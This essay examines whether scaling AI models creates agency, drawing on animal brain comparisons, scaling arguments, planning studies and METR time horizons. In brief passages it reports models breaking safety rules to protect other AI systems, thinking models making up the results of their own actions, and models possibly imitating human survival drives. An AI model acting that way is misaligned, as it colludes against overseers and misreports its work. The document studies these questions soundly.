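The rats were responding to a need they already had, so this is not evidence of planning for a future one. Their response was also Pavlovian, since the salt came whatever they did. In the experiments by Balleine and colleagues, rats often had to taste a food in their new state before they adjusted an action that did not lead directly to the reward. An inborn drive may therefore change the appeal of a signal immediately, but take longer to affect a sequence of actions.

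The boundary between the subsystems is less clear than Byrnes's division suggests. Genes mark out the main areas of the cortex before the senses have supplied much information. Byrnes can accept this, because a learning system may have inborn structure without inborn knowledge. The amygdala is a more serious problem, because Byrnes puts it in the learning subsystem but at least some of its circuits seem to belong in the other one. In 2014, Cory Root and colleagues silenced part of the amygdala in mice and disrupted their inborn reactions to smells, including their avoidance of a chemical found in fox droppings.

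Inborn drives also don't determine everything an animal wants. No gene specifies a desire to finish a novel or save for a house, and people can fast for days for a belief. Byrnes attributes these goals to learning combined with inborn social drives, such as a desire for approval. That is plausible, but nobody has identified the circuits behind most human social drives. Until someone does, it will be hard to tell how much of a complex goal comes from an inborn drive and how much from experience.

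Neuron counts show that the cortex can grow without a similar increase in the older parts of the brain. Herculano-Houzel and colleagues found about 0.7 billion neurons outside the cortex and cerebellum in both elephants and humans, although humans have three times as many cortical neurons as elephants. The minke whale has only 88 million neurons in these regions. The comparison is rough because these regions include the striatum and thalamus as well as the hypothalamus and brainstem. A region's neuron count also doesn't indicate how many drives it produces.

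The dopamine fibres found in both birds and mammals also fit Byrnes's account. They carry signals from the midbrain, at the top of the brainstem, to the associative areas of the pallium. Güntürkün and colleagues say these fibres provide feedback about successful actions and help select relevant information. In both crows and chimpanzees, then, the brain areas that support intelligent behaviour receive signals about success from a much older region.

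If Byrnes is broadly right, a larger cortex serves goals it did not create. It can find better ways of satisfying hunger, predict obstacles further ahead and attach an old drive to a new object, such as a tool or a token. An animal with a very capable cortex could still do little if its drives were weak or easily satisfied. Two species with equally good cortices might also behave quite differently because one has a strong drive to explore or store food and the other does not. Researchers who found a difference in their planning would have to establish whether one species is worse at working out what to do or has less reason to do it.

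## The argument from bigger brains to agentic AI

If a larger cortex mainly helps an animal reach goals that come from older parts of its brain, then making an AI model larger might not give it any goals at all. The opposite expectation is that AI models will become agentic simply by getting bigger, so that they choose and adjust their own actions in pursuit of goals. Comparisons between species seem to support this. The argument has four premises:

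1. Species with more neurons plan better.
2. They plan better because they have more neurons, not because of something else that tends to go with a large brain.
3. Parameters, or the computation used in training, do for an artificial network what neurons do for a brain.
4. What size adds to an animal, it would also add to a system that nobody built to act.

If all four premises are true, we should expect scale alone to produce agentic AI. The argument depends on every premise, so even modest doubts about each can make it unlikely that all four are true. Someone who gives each premise a 70% chance, assuming the earlier ones are true, should give all four only a 24% chance (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7). The conclusion may be true even if the argument fails, because larger models could become agentic for some other reason.

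### Claims about intelligence

Two essays by widely read bloggers rely on parts of this argument, but neither makes all of it. Gwern Branwen's *The Scaling Hypothesis* (2020) sets out the "strong scaling hypothesis", the idea that once researchers have an architecture that works at any size, they can train ever larger networks and more sophisticated behaviour will emerge without anyone designing it. On this view, powerful networks are weak ones scaled up, much as human brains look like scaled-up primate brains. The essay attributes to the AI company DeepMind a weaker version, in which size helps only after researchers have found the right algorithm for each part of a mammalian brain.

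The essay's main evidence was GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI announced in 2020. It had 175 billion parameters, 117 times as many as its predecessor, and could pick up a new task from a few examples in the prompt. Branwen attributes this ability to what a model must learn to predict text well. An untrained model needs eight bits of information to specify each character, while one that has learned how often letters and spaces occur needs about five. Later gains are much smaller. Learning to refer to Janelle as "she", instead of guessing between "he" and "she", saves less than 0.02 bits per character. People reach about 0.7 bits, and Branwen argues that a model can close the remaining gap only by learning about causes, common sense and people's schemes. A large network has room to keep learning after a small one gets stuck on easier patterns.

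In *Why Should Intelligence Be Related To Neuron Count?* (Astral Codex Ten, 2025), Scott Alexander offers a different explanation for why intelligence seems to increase with the number of cortical neurons in animals and the number of parameters in AI models. He tentatively suggests that a brain has more concepts to store than neurons, so each neuron helps represent several concepts, which makes the representations less precise. More neurons reduce this overlap and let the brain search more possible solutions before it loses track of the problem. A friend he quotes adds that a network with spare capacity has many ways to represent a good answer, so it finds one sooner.

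If Alexander is right, size could plausibly improve planning, because small errors accumulate over the steps of a plan. But his essay is only about intelligence, and a system could become much better at solving puzzles without starting to pursue goals. Branwen makes a claim about agency in an appendix, but he bases it on the text that models learn from rather than on the comparison with brains.

### Is the human brain just a bigger primate brain?

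The evidence that having more neurons makes animals plan better is incomplete. Birds with more pallial neurons innovate more, but nobody has tested planning in enough species to separate the effect of neuron number from the effects of wiring, habitat and body size.

The description of the human brain as a scaled-up primate brain is also open to dispute. One result supporting it was that our brain is only 10% heavier than expected for a primate of our body mass. Miller and colleagues (2019) object that such results may mislead because the regressions behind them ignore shared ancestry. However, the scaling hypothesis depends on whether a human brain works like a larger monkey brain, not on this figure. Neuron counts can't establish whether it does, because they don't measure connections.

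AI Impacts suggested that if birds and primates reach similar intelligence with differently organised brains, workable architectures may be fairly easy to find once there are enough neurons, though it called this speculative. But birds and primates also inherited similar brainstems from a common ancestor, including circuits that seem to help produce their drives, so comparing them tells us little about how a large network would behave without such circuits.

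### How many neurons is a parameter worth?

Alexander treats parameters as roughly equivalent to neurons, but a parameter is more like a synapse, a connection between two neurons. A cortical neuron has somewhere between 1,000 and 10,000 synapses. We can convert GPT-3's parameters into neurons by dividing:

equivalent neurons = parameters / parameters per neuron

| Assumption | Neurons equivalent to GPT-3 | Comparison with animals |
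|---|---|---|
| One parameter per neuron | 175 billion | More than ten human cortices |
| 1,000 parameters per neuron | 175 million | Between the cortex of a rat and that of a cat |
| 10,000 parameters per neuron | 17.5 million | About half the cortex of a rat |

The same model could therefore rank above a human or below a rat. The comparison also depends on which part of the brain we use. At 1,000 synapses per neuron, the human cortex has about 16 trillion connections, about 91 times as many as GPT-3 has parameters. But GPT-3 handles only text. If 6% of the cortex deals with language, that part has about a trillion connections, less than six times GPT-3's total. Synapses are also noisier than parameters, but they can keep changing while the brain is in use, whereas parameters normally stay fixed after training.

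The argument doesn't require an exact conversion between neurons and parameters, as long as adding either has the same kind of effect. But it is unclear even how large an increase in parameters would match a given increase in neurons. In a simple network where every unit connects to every unit in the next layer, doubling the units in each layer quadruples the connections. The chimpanzee has six times as many pallial neurons as the raven, which could therefore correspond to six times as many parameters or to 36 times as many.

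Larger models also usually train on more data, while an animal with more neurons doesn't automatically get more experience. A person who read 250 words a minute without a break for 80 years would read about 10.5 billion words, roughly a tenth or less of what large language models train on. Some of the benefit of scale in AI may come from this extra text, which has no close equivalent in comparisons between species. Scale clearly makes models more capable, but we can't use animal data to predict how much better a model ten times larger should be at planning.

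### Every animal is already an agent

The argument's most serious problem is that it assumes size would have the same effect on a system that nobody built to act. Every animal in the comparisons descends from animals that had to find food, avoid danger and reproduce. As The Transmitter points out, even the nematode *C. elegans* follows chemical gradients, and fruit flies court mates. *The Cartesian Cut in Agentic AI* (2026) extends the point to *E. coli* bacteria, which have no neurons but still steer towards better surroundings.

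The data can therefore show that a bigger brain extends agency in animals that already have it, but not that size creates agency. Similarly, comparing cars could show that bigger engines make them faster, but not that a big enough engine could drive without the rest of the car.

A defender of the argument could reply that a bacterium isn't a full agent, since it probably doesn't know what effects its movements have. Larger brains may have turned such simple control into action based on knowledge. But those brains grew in animals that were already steering their bodies towards food, whereas a language model that has only learned to predict text has no such control to build on.

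*The Cartesian Cut in Agentic AI* emphasises that prediction evolved in brains because it improved the control of action, whereas developers of language models start with prediction and add control afterwards. *Agency in Humans and AI* (2026), a University of Michigan working paper, argues that agency was a key driver of the evolution of intelligence, because acting gives an animal advantages in learning and solving problems. If so, large brains and sophisticated agency are linked partly because animals that were already agents benefited from larger brains.

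### Learning agency from text

The best reply is that language models learn from text written by agents, so they don't start from nothing. In the appendix on agency, Branwen argues that a model trained on human writing learns to imitate people who plan and act, and that a sufficiently accurate simulation of an agent is an agent. One example is SayCan, a system that used a language model to direct a robot. When told to fetch a can of Coke, the robot could work out the steps and bring it back. Branwen suggests that a model would fail to learn how to pursue goals from so many examples only if it was too small or had too little data.

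Scale is important on this account because a larger model can imitate agents more accurately. But it replaces the original argument with one in which agency comes from the training text, so the comparison between species is no longer needed.

Branwen doubts that removing human text would solve the problem. Treating a river as if it wanted to reach the lowest point is often an easier way to predict its course than calculating the water's movement step by step. A model that had to predict many different physical systems might learn this shortcut and, with it, a general concept of an agent, though having that concept would not by itself make the model an agent. Branwen accepts that a single problem, such as Pluto's orbit, probably wouldn't be enough, and that only experiments can show how much variety it would take.

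The same doubt applies to human text. A model can continue a miser's diary and then a spendthrift's, so it can represent both goals without favouring either. Drives that almost all writers share are harder to dismiss. If nearly everyone in the training text wants to stay alive, a model might imitate that desire whichever person it is imitating. *AI Safety* (2026) suggests that imitated human drives could explain why some models have broken safety rules to protect other AI systems, though doing so doesn't obviously help with the user's task.

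A model trained only to imitate also needs separate software to act. This software usually turns the model's text into actions, such as running a program or searching the web, and adds the results to the next prompt. It also manages memory and permissions, and controls when the system retries or stops. *The Cartesian Cut in Agentic AI* notes that the same model can be reliable or surprisingly unstable depending on how the software handles these tasks. Some of the system's agency therefore lies outside the network, and adding parameters doesn't change that part.

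### Capable AI without goals of its own

The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and his colleagues argue in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen et al., 2025) that developers could build highly capable AI that isn't an agent. They divide agency into intelligence, goal-directedness and affordances (the actions available to a system), and argue that a dangerous agent needs all three. Scale mainly increases intelligence, while affordances depend largely on what people connect the model to.

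Goal-directedness, in their sense, means preferring one outcome to another when all else is equal. A chess program, for example, prefers winning to losing. They argue that a model trained only to match the distribution of human text has no such preference. But developers usually add goals later, through instruction tuning, which trains the model to follow requests, and reinforcement learning from people's ratings of its answers. Even without these steps, a model can serve a goal if the prompt states one and other software carries out the model's answers.

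The same paper warns that a model imitating people may also imitate their goals. Its proposed alternative, Scientist AI, would therefore learn to explain what people write rather than to continue it. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) develops this idea. If a diarist writes "I must survive at any cost", the training data would record that the diarist wrote this. Given such records, the model would estimate how likely claims about the world are to be true. Its training would never reward a prediction for its effects on the world. If users wanted a plan, separate software would propose actions, and the model would estimate the harm each could cause.

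A predictor could still influence events, for instance if an election forecast changed how people voted. If developers rewarded it for being accurate over the long run, it might even learn to make the world more predictable. The 2026 paper answers that training should use only a fixed set of records, so that it never favours a predictor for changing the world. The paper also derives a limit on the remaining risk:

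probability of a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R

R is the largest share of dangerous predictors among possible predictors that do equally well on the training objective, before training favours any of them. C is the largest factor by which training could multiply that share. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the probability would be at most one in a million. The paper argues that both should be small, but it only lists requirements for the step that would convert ordinary text into suitable records, so no complete system exists in which to measure them.

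Scientist AI therefore doesn't yet prove that very capable AI can remain non-agentic. People could also turn it into an agent by repeatedly asking what an agent would do next and carrying out the answers. But the proposal exposes a gap in the argument from bigger brains, because better prediction doesn't by itself imply a preference about what happens.

Tomasello (2025) proposes in *How to make artificial agents more like natural agents* that developers who want human-like AI should study how agency evolved. In his sequence of levels of control, language came last, when humans used it to coordinate shared goals, whereas language models start with language and get control over actions later. If Tomasello is right, making a model larger won't supply a missing level of control, such as the ability to monitor its own decisions. But AI may not have to follow the same route, since much of the brain's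 organisation may reflect its energy needs and evolutionary history rather than what intelligence requires.

### What each view predicts

Each view implies something different about what should happen when researchers change a model's size or its training.

| View | Larger model, same pretraining | Same size, other changes |
|---|---|---|
| Scale alone creates agency | Pursues goals more consistently, even when nobody gives it one | Changes in training matter much less than size |
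| Models learn agency by imitation (Branwen) | Imitates agents more accurately | Removing human text weakens agency but may not prevent it |
| Prediction needn't create goals (Bengio and colleagues) | Predicts better; gains goals only if it imitates people who have them | Reinforcement learning adds or strengthens goals |
| Agency depends on how control is organised (Tomasello) | Improves at the kind of agency it already has | New levels of control produce new kinds of agency |

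All four views are compatible with larger models planning better when a prompt gives them a goal, so that result alone can't decide between them. A more informative test would be to train models of several sizes on the same text, without reinforcement learning, and see whether the larger ones pursue a consistent goal when the prompt doesn't supply one. Researchers could then give every model the same reinforcement learning. If consistent goals appeared only after that step, and in small models as well as large ones, reinforcement learning would be the better explanation. If they appeared in large models before that step, the cause could be either scale or better imitation of people. To tell which, researchers would have to repeat the experiment with models that had never learned from human text.

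## Planning and long tasks in larger language models

Developers often release families of language models that share an architecture and much of their training but differ in size. Comparing models within a family therefore tests the effect of size better than comparing species does. Larger models are better at planning a word or two ahead and at carrying out long tasks, but how much size helps depends heavily on the task and the model's training.

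### Planning one word ahead

In 2025, Jack Lindsey and colleagues found evidence that a language model can plan a sentence, even though it writes only one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. They gave Claude 3.5 Haiku, a model from the AI company Anthropic, the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and the model added "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". It used an internal representation of the planned word, "rabbit", to write the line. When the researchers changed this representation, the model ended the line with a different word and also changed the words leading up to it.

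This is latent planning, which takes place in a model's activations (the numbers its units pass to one another) and isn't written out in its text. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) tested whether it depends on model size, using five Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters.

They required both forward and backward planning before calling something latent planning. In forward planning, the model represents a later word internally, and this representation causes it to write that word. In backward planning, the same representation also shapes the words in between, so that the later word fits. For example, a model completing "The capital of Texas" may represent Austin before it writes "is". But it would write "is" whatever the capital was, so this isn't backward planning.

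Predicting a model's later words from its activations is also not enough to show that the model planned them. A model that always wrote 0, 2, 4, 6 would be completely predictable without planning anything.

The main test used sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is". The natural continuation is "an accountant", but a model has a basis for writing "an" only if it has already selected a word that begins with a vowel sound. Since "a" is much more common, a model that doesn't plan ahead will usually write "a". All five models did well on sentences that needed "a". On sentences that needed "an", the models with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters always failed, those with 4 and 8 billion did progressively better, and only the 14-billion-parameter model got more than 80% right.

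The smaller models sometimes failed even when they could work out the answer. In another task, the model had to continue "There were 5 dogs but 4 left. Now there". Models with fewer than 14 billion parameters could do the subtraction but did not use the result to choose the verb, so they wrote phrases like "there are 1 dog". A Spanish version, in which the model had to choose between "el" and "la", was less successful.

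Hanna and Ameisen then looked for the cause inside the models using transcoders, extra networks that translate part of a model's activity into separate features. Each feature ideally stands for one concept, and most are inactive at any moment. When the 14-billion-parameter model reached "is" in the accountant sentence, features for accounting were active and fed into other features that made "an" more likely.

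To test whether these features mattered, the researchers switched them off in sentences that a model had got right, and made them five times as active in sentences it had got wrong. Switching them off made the correct "an" less likely, while boosting them made it much more likely. Both changes had little effect on sentences that needed "a", as one would expect if the models write "a" by default. Boosting random features didn't help.

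A simpler explanation is that "accountant" directly favours "an" because the two words often appear together. Hanna and Ameisen tested this by boosting the planning features while holding all other features fixed. The effect was much weaker, and boosting now hurt as often as it helped, so the planned word must work largely through intermediate features. A model might also treat "an accountant" as a single unit, but that seems unlikely for a phrase like "is 1 dog left".

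Boosting also worked in the 4- and 8-billion-parameter models. Those models had far fewer active planning features when they failed than when they succeeded, and the two smallest models rarely had any. In this family, larger size seems to have first made planning possible and then made it reliable.

Hanna and Ameisen suggest that size matters because a model has to learn each kind of backward planning separately, and a small network lacks the capacity for all of them. The mechanism for choosing "an" before "accountant", for example, doesn't help a model write a couplet. Pretraining may also do little to encourage planning. If a model wrongly predicts "a", the training text still supplies the correct "an" before the model has to predict "accountant", so the mistake does little harm. Reinforcement learning can make a model continue from its own words, including its mistakes, which may encourage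 planning more. If so, a change in training could produce planning in a smaller model, though Hanna and Ameisen did not test this.

### Rhyming couplets

Planning a whole line of verse is much harder than choosing an article such as "a" or "an". Hanna and Ameisen gave the Qwen-3 models 985 opening lines and asked for a second line that rhymed. The 14-billion-parameter model produced a rhyme about 60% of the time, but mostly without planning the line. Near the end of the second line, features that detect the approaching end of a line became active, and the model then retrieved the rhyme sound from the end of the first line.

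When the researchers replaced the original rhyme sound with a new one, the larger models switched to the new rhyme about 40% of the time, which is forward planning. But the rest of the line didn't lead up to the new rhyme any better than the original line had, so there was no strong evidence of backward planning. In a small minority of couplets, larger models seemed to prepare a short phrase, such as "in the night", before reaching the rhyming word.

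*Where's the Plan?* (Ma and Rui, May 2026) extended the comparison to 14 models from three families: Qwen3, Google's Gemma-3 and Meta's Llama-3. It focused on the line break between the two lines, where a model that plans ahead might store the rhyme before writing the second line.

They first trained a simple classifier to predict the model's rhyming word from its activations at the line break. The classifier's advantage at the line break over the next position was larger in bigger models, and it was clear in the largest model of each of the three families. In ordinary prose, a similar classifier predicted a word eight tokens ahead no better than guessing from word frequency.

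The model could contain this information without using it, so Ma and Rui inserted activations from a run with a different rhyme into the original run. For example, when they replaced activations for a line ending in "fright" with those for a line ending in "fear", the model wrote "and hoped that someone would appear". The table shows how often the rhyme changed when they replaced the activations at the last word of the first line or at the line break.

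| Model | Replaced at the last word | Replaced at the line break |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 14 billion | 63% | 7% |
| Qwen3, 32 billion | 76% | 1% |
| Gemma-3, 12 billion | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma-3, 27 billion | 85% | 67% |
| Llama-3, 8 billion | 79% | 0% |
| Llama-3, 70 billion | 75% | 2% |

Only the largest Gemma model used what it had stored at the line break. Most of the others evidently took the rhyme from the last word of the first line. In Gemma, five attention heads (components that move information between positions in the text) accounted for almost all of the effect.

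Size could still matter within the Gemma family, since the 12-billion-parameter model showed no such effect. But a Llama model more than twice as large as the biggest Gemma didn't show it either, so something about Gemma's architecture or training must also matter, though Ma and Rui don't know what. Each percentage comes from only five pairs of opening lines, with 20 completions each, but a second method gave the same result for the largest model in each family.

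A model could store the rhyme early without planning the line around it. Ma and Rui tested whether the stored information changed the rhyme, but not whether it changed the earlier words to suit the rhyme. Their results therefore show forward planning in Gemma, but not whether it also plans backward. The leading models of late 2026 are far more capable than any in either study, so we can learn more from the experiments about how latent planning begins than about how far it now extends.

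### Carrying out a plan

A model can have a good plan and still fail to carry it out. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) measured execution separately from planning by giving models the plan. Each model received a list of five-letter words, each paired with a whole number from −99 to 99. In each turn it was given one word and had to look up the word's number and add it to a running total. It didn't have to decide what to do or know anything that wasn't on the list.

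Small improvements in accuracy can make a large difference to a task like this. Suppose a model gets each step right with probability p, regardless of what happened before, and can't recover from a mistake. Its chance of completing H steps is p multiplied by itself H times. To find the number of steps at which its success rate is s, we solve for H:

p^H = s

H × ln(p) = ln(s)

H = ln(s) / ln(p)

The horizon length, H = ln(s)/ln(p), is the number of steps a model can complete with probability s of making no mistakes, where p is its chance of getting each step right. For a 50% chance of success, the horizon is 69 steps if the model gets 99% of steps right and 693 steps if it gets 99.9% right. An improvement of 0.9 percentage points, which would hardly show up in a test of single steps, therefore makes the horizon ten times as long. For an 80% chance of success, the horizons are 22 and 223 steps.

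Scale could therefore matter a lot for long tasks even when it barely improves performance on short ones. Sinha and colleagues tested this with Qwen3 models of 4 to 32 billion parameters and Gemma3 models of 4 to 27 billion. All but the smallest model in each family got the first step right almost every time, but larger models still kept the total correct for many more turns. The gains did not seem to shrink as size increased, although they tested at most four sizes per family.

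The models already had the knowledge and the plan, so the extra size must have helped in some other way. One possible explanation is that a larger network contains several versions of the same circuit, whose errors partly cancel out. Chittka and Niven similarly proposed that extra copies of a circuit make perception more precise in large brains. Sinha and colleagues tried to imitate this redundancy by combining several answers from one model and didn't get the same benefit, but redundancy inside a network may work differently.

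### Mistakes that lead to more mistakes

Even Qwen3-32B, which lasted longest, fell below 50% success within 15 turns. In the formula, a 15-step horizon corresponds to about 95.5% accuracy per step, well below the model's near-perfect accuracy at the start. Its accuracy must have fallen as the task went on, contrary to the formula's assumption that p stays constant.

Two likely causes were the growing length of the conversation and the model's own mistakes, which might have made further mistakes more likely. To separate the two causes, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the model's earlier answers, making all of them correct or a chosen share of them wrong, and measured its accuracy at turn 100.

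With an entirely correct history, larger models did better, and those with more than 200 billion parameters were almost perfect, so size had largely solved the problem of length. But the more errors the researchers put into the history, the worse all the models did, including the largest, an effect the researchers call self-conditioning. A model learns in pretraining to continue a text in the most likely way, and a series of wrong totals is likely to be followed by another. Larger models are better at picking up such patterns, so there is no reason to expect size alone to fix this.

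Thinking before answering did solve the problem in this task. A thinking model writes out its reasoning first, usually after reinforcement learning has trained it to do so. Qwen3 models in thinking mode were as accurate at turn 100 when every earlier answer was wrong as when every one was right. Asking ordinary models to reason step by step did not solve the problem. Reinforcement learning may have trained the thinking models to produce correct answers instead of likely continuations. But the software also removed their reasoning from earlier turns, so they started each turn fresh. Deleting the earlier history also helped models that didn't think, which suggests that the fresh start explains at least part of the improvement.

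Training a model to think also helped far more than making it larger when the model had to add many numbers in a single answer. Without thinking, none of the models tested could reliably add more than about six numbers, not even Kimi K2, which has roughly a trillion parameters. DeepSeek-R1, the thinking version of the 670-billion-parameter DeepSeek-V3, could add more than 100. GPT-5, then OpenAI's leading model, could add 2,176 with at least 80% accuracy, compared with 432 for Claude 4 Sonnet.

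The adding task leaves out much of what makes real projects difficult. It has only one correct next step, whereas a programmer may have several good ones and can notice and fix a mistake. Sinha and colleagues accept that doing well on their task is necessary but not sufficient for long real-world tasks. But they also found self-conditioning in more realistic tests of AI agents, including one of online shopping.

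### How long a task can AI finish?

The best-known measurements of how AI models perform on longer, more realistic tasks come from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% time horizon as the task length at which it is expected to succeed half the time. Task length is the time a skilled person needs, not the time the AI spends, which is usually several times shorter when it succeeds.

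METR collects tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and pays experts to do most of them to find out how long they take. It then runs each model on the tasks and fits a curve to the results, which has this general form:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (task length / time horizon)^b)

The number b sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When the task is as long as the time horizon, the chance of success is 1 / (1 + 1), or 50%.

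The estimates have risen quickly. GPT-5, released in August 2025, had a time horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives about five hours for Claude Opus 4.5 and about 12 hours for Opus 4.6, which came out two and a half months later. By May 2026, METR was warning that its tasks were too short to reliably measure time horizons above 16 hours.

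METR's update of 20 November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues), therefore used a new set that included much longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the time horizon of the leading models doubles roughly every 3.6 months. At that rate it grows about tenfold in a year.

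The individual figures are less precise than the trend. Cotra, who works at METR, notes that the 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, because few tasks were long enough to challenge it. A tenfold increase in task length also doesn't always represent the same amount of progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that 30-minute tasks were hardly more difficult than 2-minute ones. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours.

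A time horizon also can't be converted into a number of steps with Sinha and colleagues' formula, because the formula assumes that failures come from random slips. If they did, a model would get mixed results on nearly every task close to its horizon. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. Some tasks evidently required things it couldn't do.

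METR has mostly tested models on self-contained tasks whose results a computer can check. Models do worse when the work calls for judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that AI models designed evaluations for METR's staff, who found none of them useful. Hong's *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026) describes tests at the research group Epoch AI in which none of six leading models met the group's standard for an employee.

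*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares estimates of task length based on METR's chart with data from inside AI companies. At 80% success, the estimates are 33 times as long as the tasks that models complete at OpenAI and 41 times as long as those at Google. The estimates are extrapolations rather than METR's own measurements, but the gap shows how misleading it can be to apply the chart to everyday work. A long time horizon also does not mean that a model pursues its own goals, since people set all the tasks.

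### Why the trend is not a test of size

The models on METR's chart differ in much more than size, so the chart doesn't prove that bigger models can handle longer tasks. Compared with a model from 2024, one from late 2026 has learned from different data, with better algorithms and more reinforcement learning, and it may think for longer and use better software tools. Comparing a crow with a pigeon has the same problem, because they also differ in many ways at once.

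Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, led a well-known 2020 study of how language models improve with scale. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), he states that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth in capabilities in recent years, though he still calls computing power perhaps the most important resource for AI research. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that most of the Claude models released in 2026 used fewer than 10^26 operations in training.

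Researchers often describe algorithmic progress as a saving in computation:

effective computation = computation used × efficiency of the method

Suppose a new model uses twice as much computation as an old one, and its developers' methods are six times as efficient. Its effective computation is 12 times as large, but most of the increase comes from the methods. Someone who looked only at the release dates and test scores couldn't tell how much came from each.

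Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, measured the separate contributions of training data and model design by combining data and designs from different years at the same computing budget. Between 2019 and 2025, better data improved models as much as using 12 times the computation would have, and better designs as much as using 3.7 times. They tested only pretraining, with very small models and fairly easy questions, but they clearly found large improvements that did not come from a bigger budget.

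Reinforcement learning seems to have contributed as well. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found the clearest acceleration in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check answers and reinforcement learning is easiest to apply. The timing suggests a link, but developers were also focusing on those subjects in other ways.

The effects of size and methods can't be separated completely, because some methods work better in larger training runs. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives a made-up example in which a new design saves only about 10% of the computation in a small run but makes a run 100,000 times as large four times as efficient. The fourfold gain depends on both the design and the size. An experiment on small models could therefore underestimate how much scale helps with today's methods, while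 METR's trend could easily overestimate what scale does by itself. A better test would be to train models of several sizes with the same current methods, give them the same tools and time to think, and measure the time horizon of each.

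## What makes a language model pursue goals consistently

A language model can have every ability a task needs and still do the task badly, because it stops checking too soon or follows a distraction. METR's time horizons can't separate this from a lack of ability, since a failed task counts the same either way. Agency depends on both having abilities and using them for a goal, so it helps to measure the two separately.

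### Using the abilities it has

Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, define goal-directedness as a model's tendency to use its abilities and resources to achieve a given goal. They compare the model's actual score on a task with the score its abilities would allow:

goal-directedness = (actual score − random score) / (score its abilities allow − random score)

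The random score is what a model would get by acting at random. A model that does no better than this has a goal-directedness of 0, and one that makes full use of its abilities has a goal-directedness of 1, even if those abilities are poor. Goal-directedness means something different in animal research, where outcome devaluation tests whether a rat acts because it wants the food.

Suppose a model has to build the tallest possible tower from two of five blocks, each between 5 and 10 centimetres high. Two blocks picked at random make a tower of 15 centimetres on average. The model can measure blocks well enough to average 17 centimetres, but its towers average only 16:

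(16 − 15) / (17 − 15) = 0.5

A second model measures less accurately, so its towers could average at most 16 centimetres. If they reach that average, its goal-directedness is 1, even though they are no taller than the first model's.

Everitt and colleagues used this tower as one of four tasks. Each measurement had a random error, typically about 10% of the block's height, and the model could take an unlimited number of measurements. In another task, the model was given the heights and had to divide all the blocks between two towers of nearly equal height. A third task also required it to build the towers, while the software replaced some of its actions with random ones and sometimes inserted irrelevant text from Wikipedia. The last task combined measuring, planning and building.

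The researchers tested each of the model's skills separately to find out how well its abilities would allow it to perform. For example, they asked the model to estimate the height of a single block and recorded its errors. They then simulated a builder that made errors of the same size but always used the two blocks that seemed tallest.

They tested eight models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025, and most did not make full use of their abilities. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest. The most common failing was too little measuring. Every model measured each block fewer times when measuring was the first step of a larger task than when it was the whole task. This matters because averaging reduces the error:

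typical error of the average = typical error of one measurement / √(number of measurements)

Averaging nine measurements of a 9-centimetre block reduces the typical error from 0.9 centimetres to 0.3. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured five blocks once each, noted that it should probably take more measurements, and built its towers without taking them.

The Gemini models generally did better when the researchers led them through the same steps in one long conversation than when they had to manage the whole task themselves, so the length of the conversation doesn't fully explain the poor performance. Lack of ability doesn't explain it either. GPT-4 and GPT-4o could carry out a building plan almost perfectly when that was all they had to do, but they did no better than other models when they also had to make the plan.

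The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks, so goal-directedness seems to be a fairly stable property of a model. Encouragement had a limited effect. Gemini 2.0 Flash built better towers when told to "really go for it" and worse ones when told that its answer didn't matter. Even with encouragement, it did not do as well as its abilities allowed.

A model with a low score may still be pursuing a goal. Developers often train models to be brief and to finish promptly, which conflicts with measuring a block nine times. Animals make a similar trade-off between getting food and saving energy. The formula covers only the goal in the prompt, so it can't measure how strongly a model pursues goals it acquired in training.

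We also can't tell from these results whether larger models are more goal-directed, because the developers have not published the models' sizes. The researchers had to leave out thinking models, which often made up the results of their own actions. The leading models of late 2026 can finish far longer tasks than the eight models tested, so these scores are a poor guide to how the newer models behave.

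### The attraction of a useless key

In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) later tested a model that does reason before it acts, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, which has about 20 billion parameters. The model was given a text map of a grid with walls and had to reach a goal square one move at a time. A standard search program computed the best moves for comparison.

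The model made more mistakes on larger grids and on grids with more walls. Rotating a grid, reflecting it or swapping the start and the goal made no reliable difference, so the model was probably responding to the structure of the problem rather than to a familiar layout.

In some grids a locked door blocked the way, and the model had to fetch a key first. It reached the goal in all 100 runs. The researchers then removed the door and left the key, which was now useless. The model still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wasted moves took it closer to the key. When two equally short routes led to the goal and one had a key on it, the model picked up the key in 67% of runs.

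The model may have learned this preference for taking keys from its training text, since keys are usually worth taking in stories and games. If so, the preference resembles an animal's habit. The model was still pursuing the goal, which it reached in 99% of the runs with a useless key and no door, but it was evidently responding to something else too.

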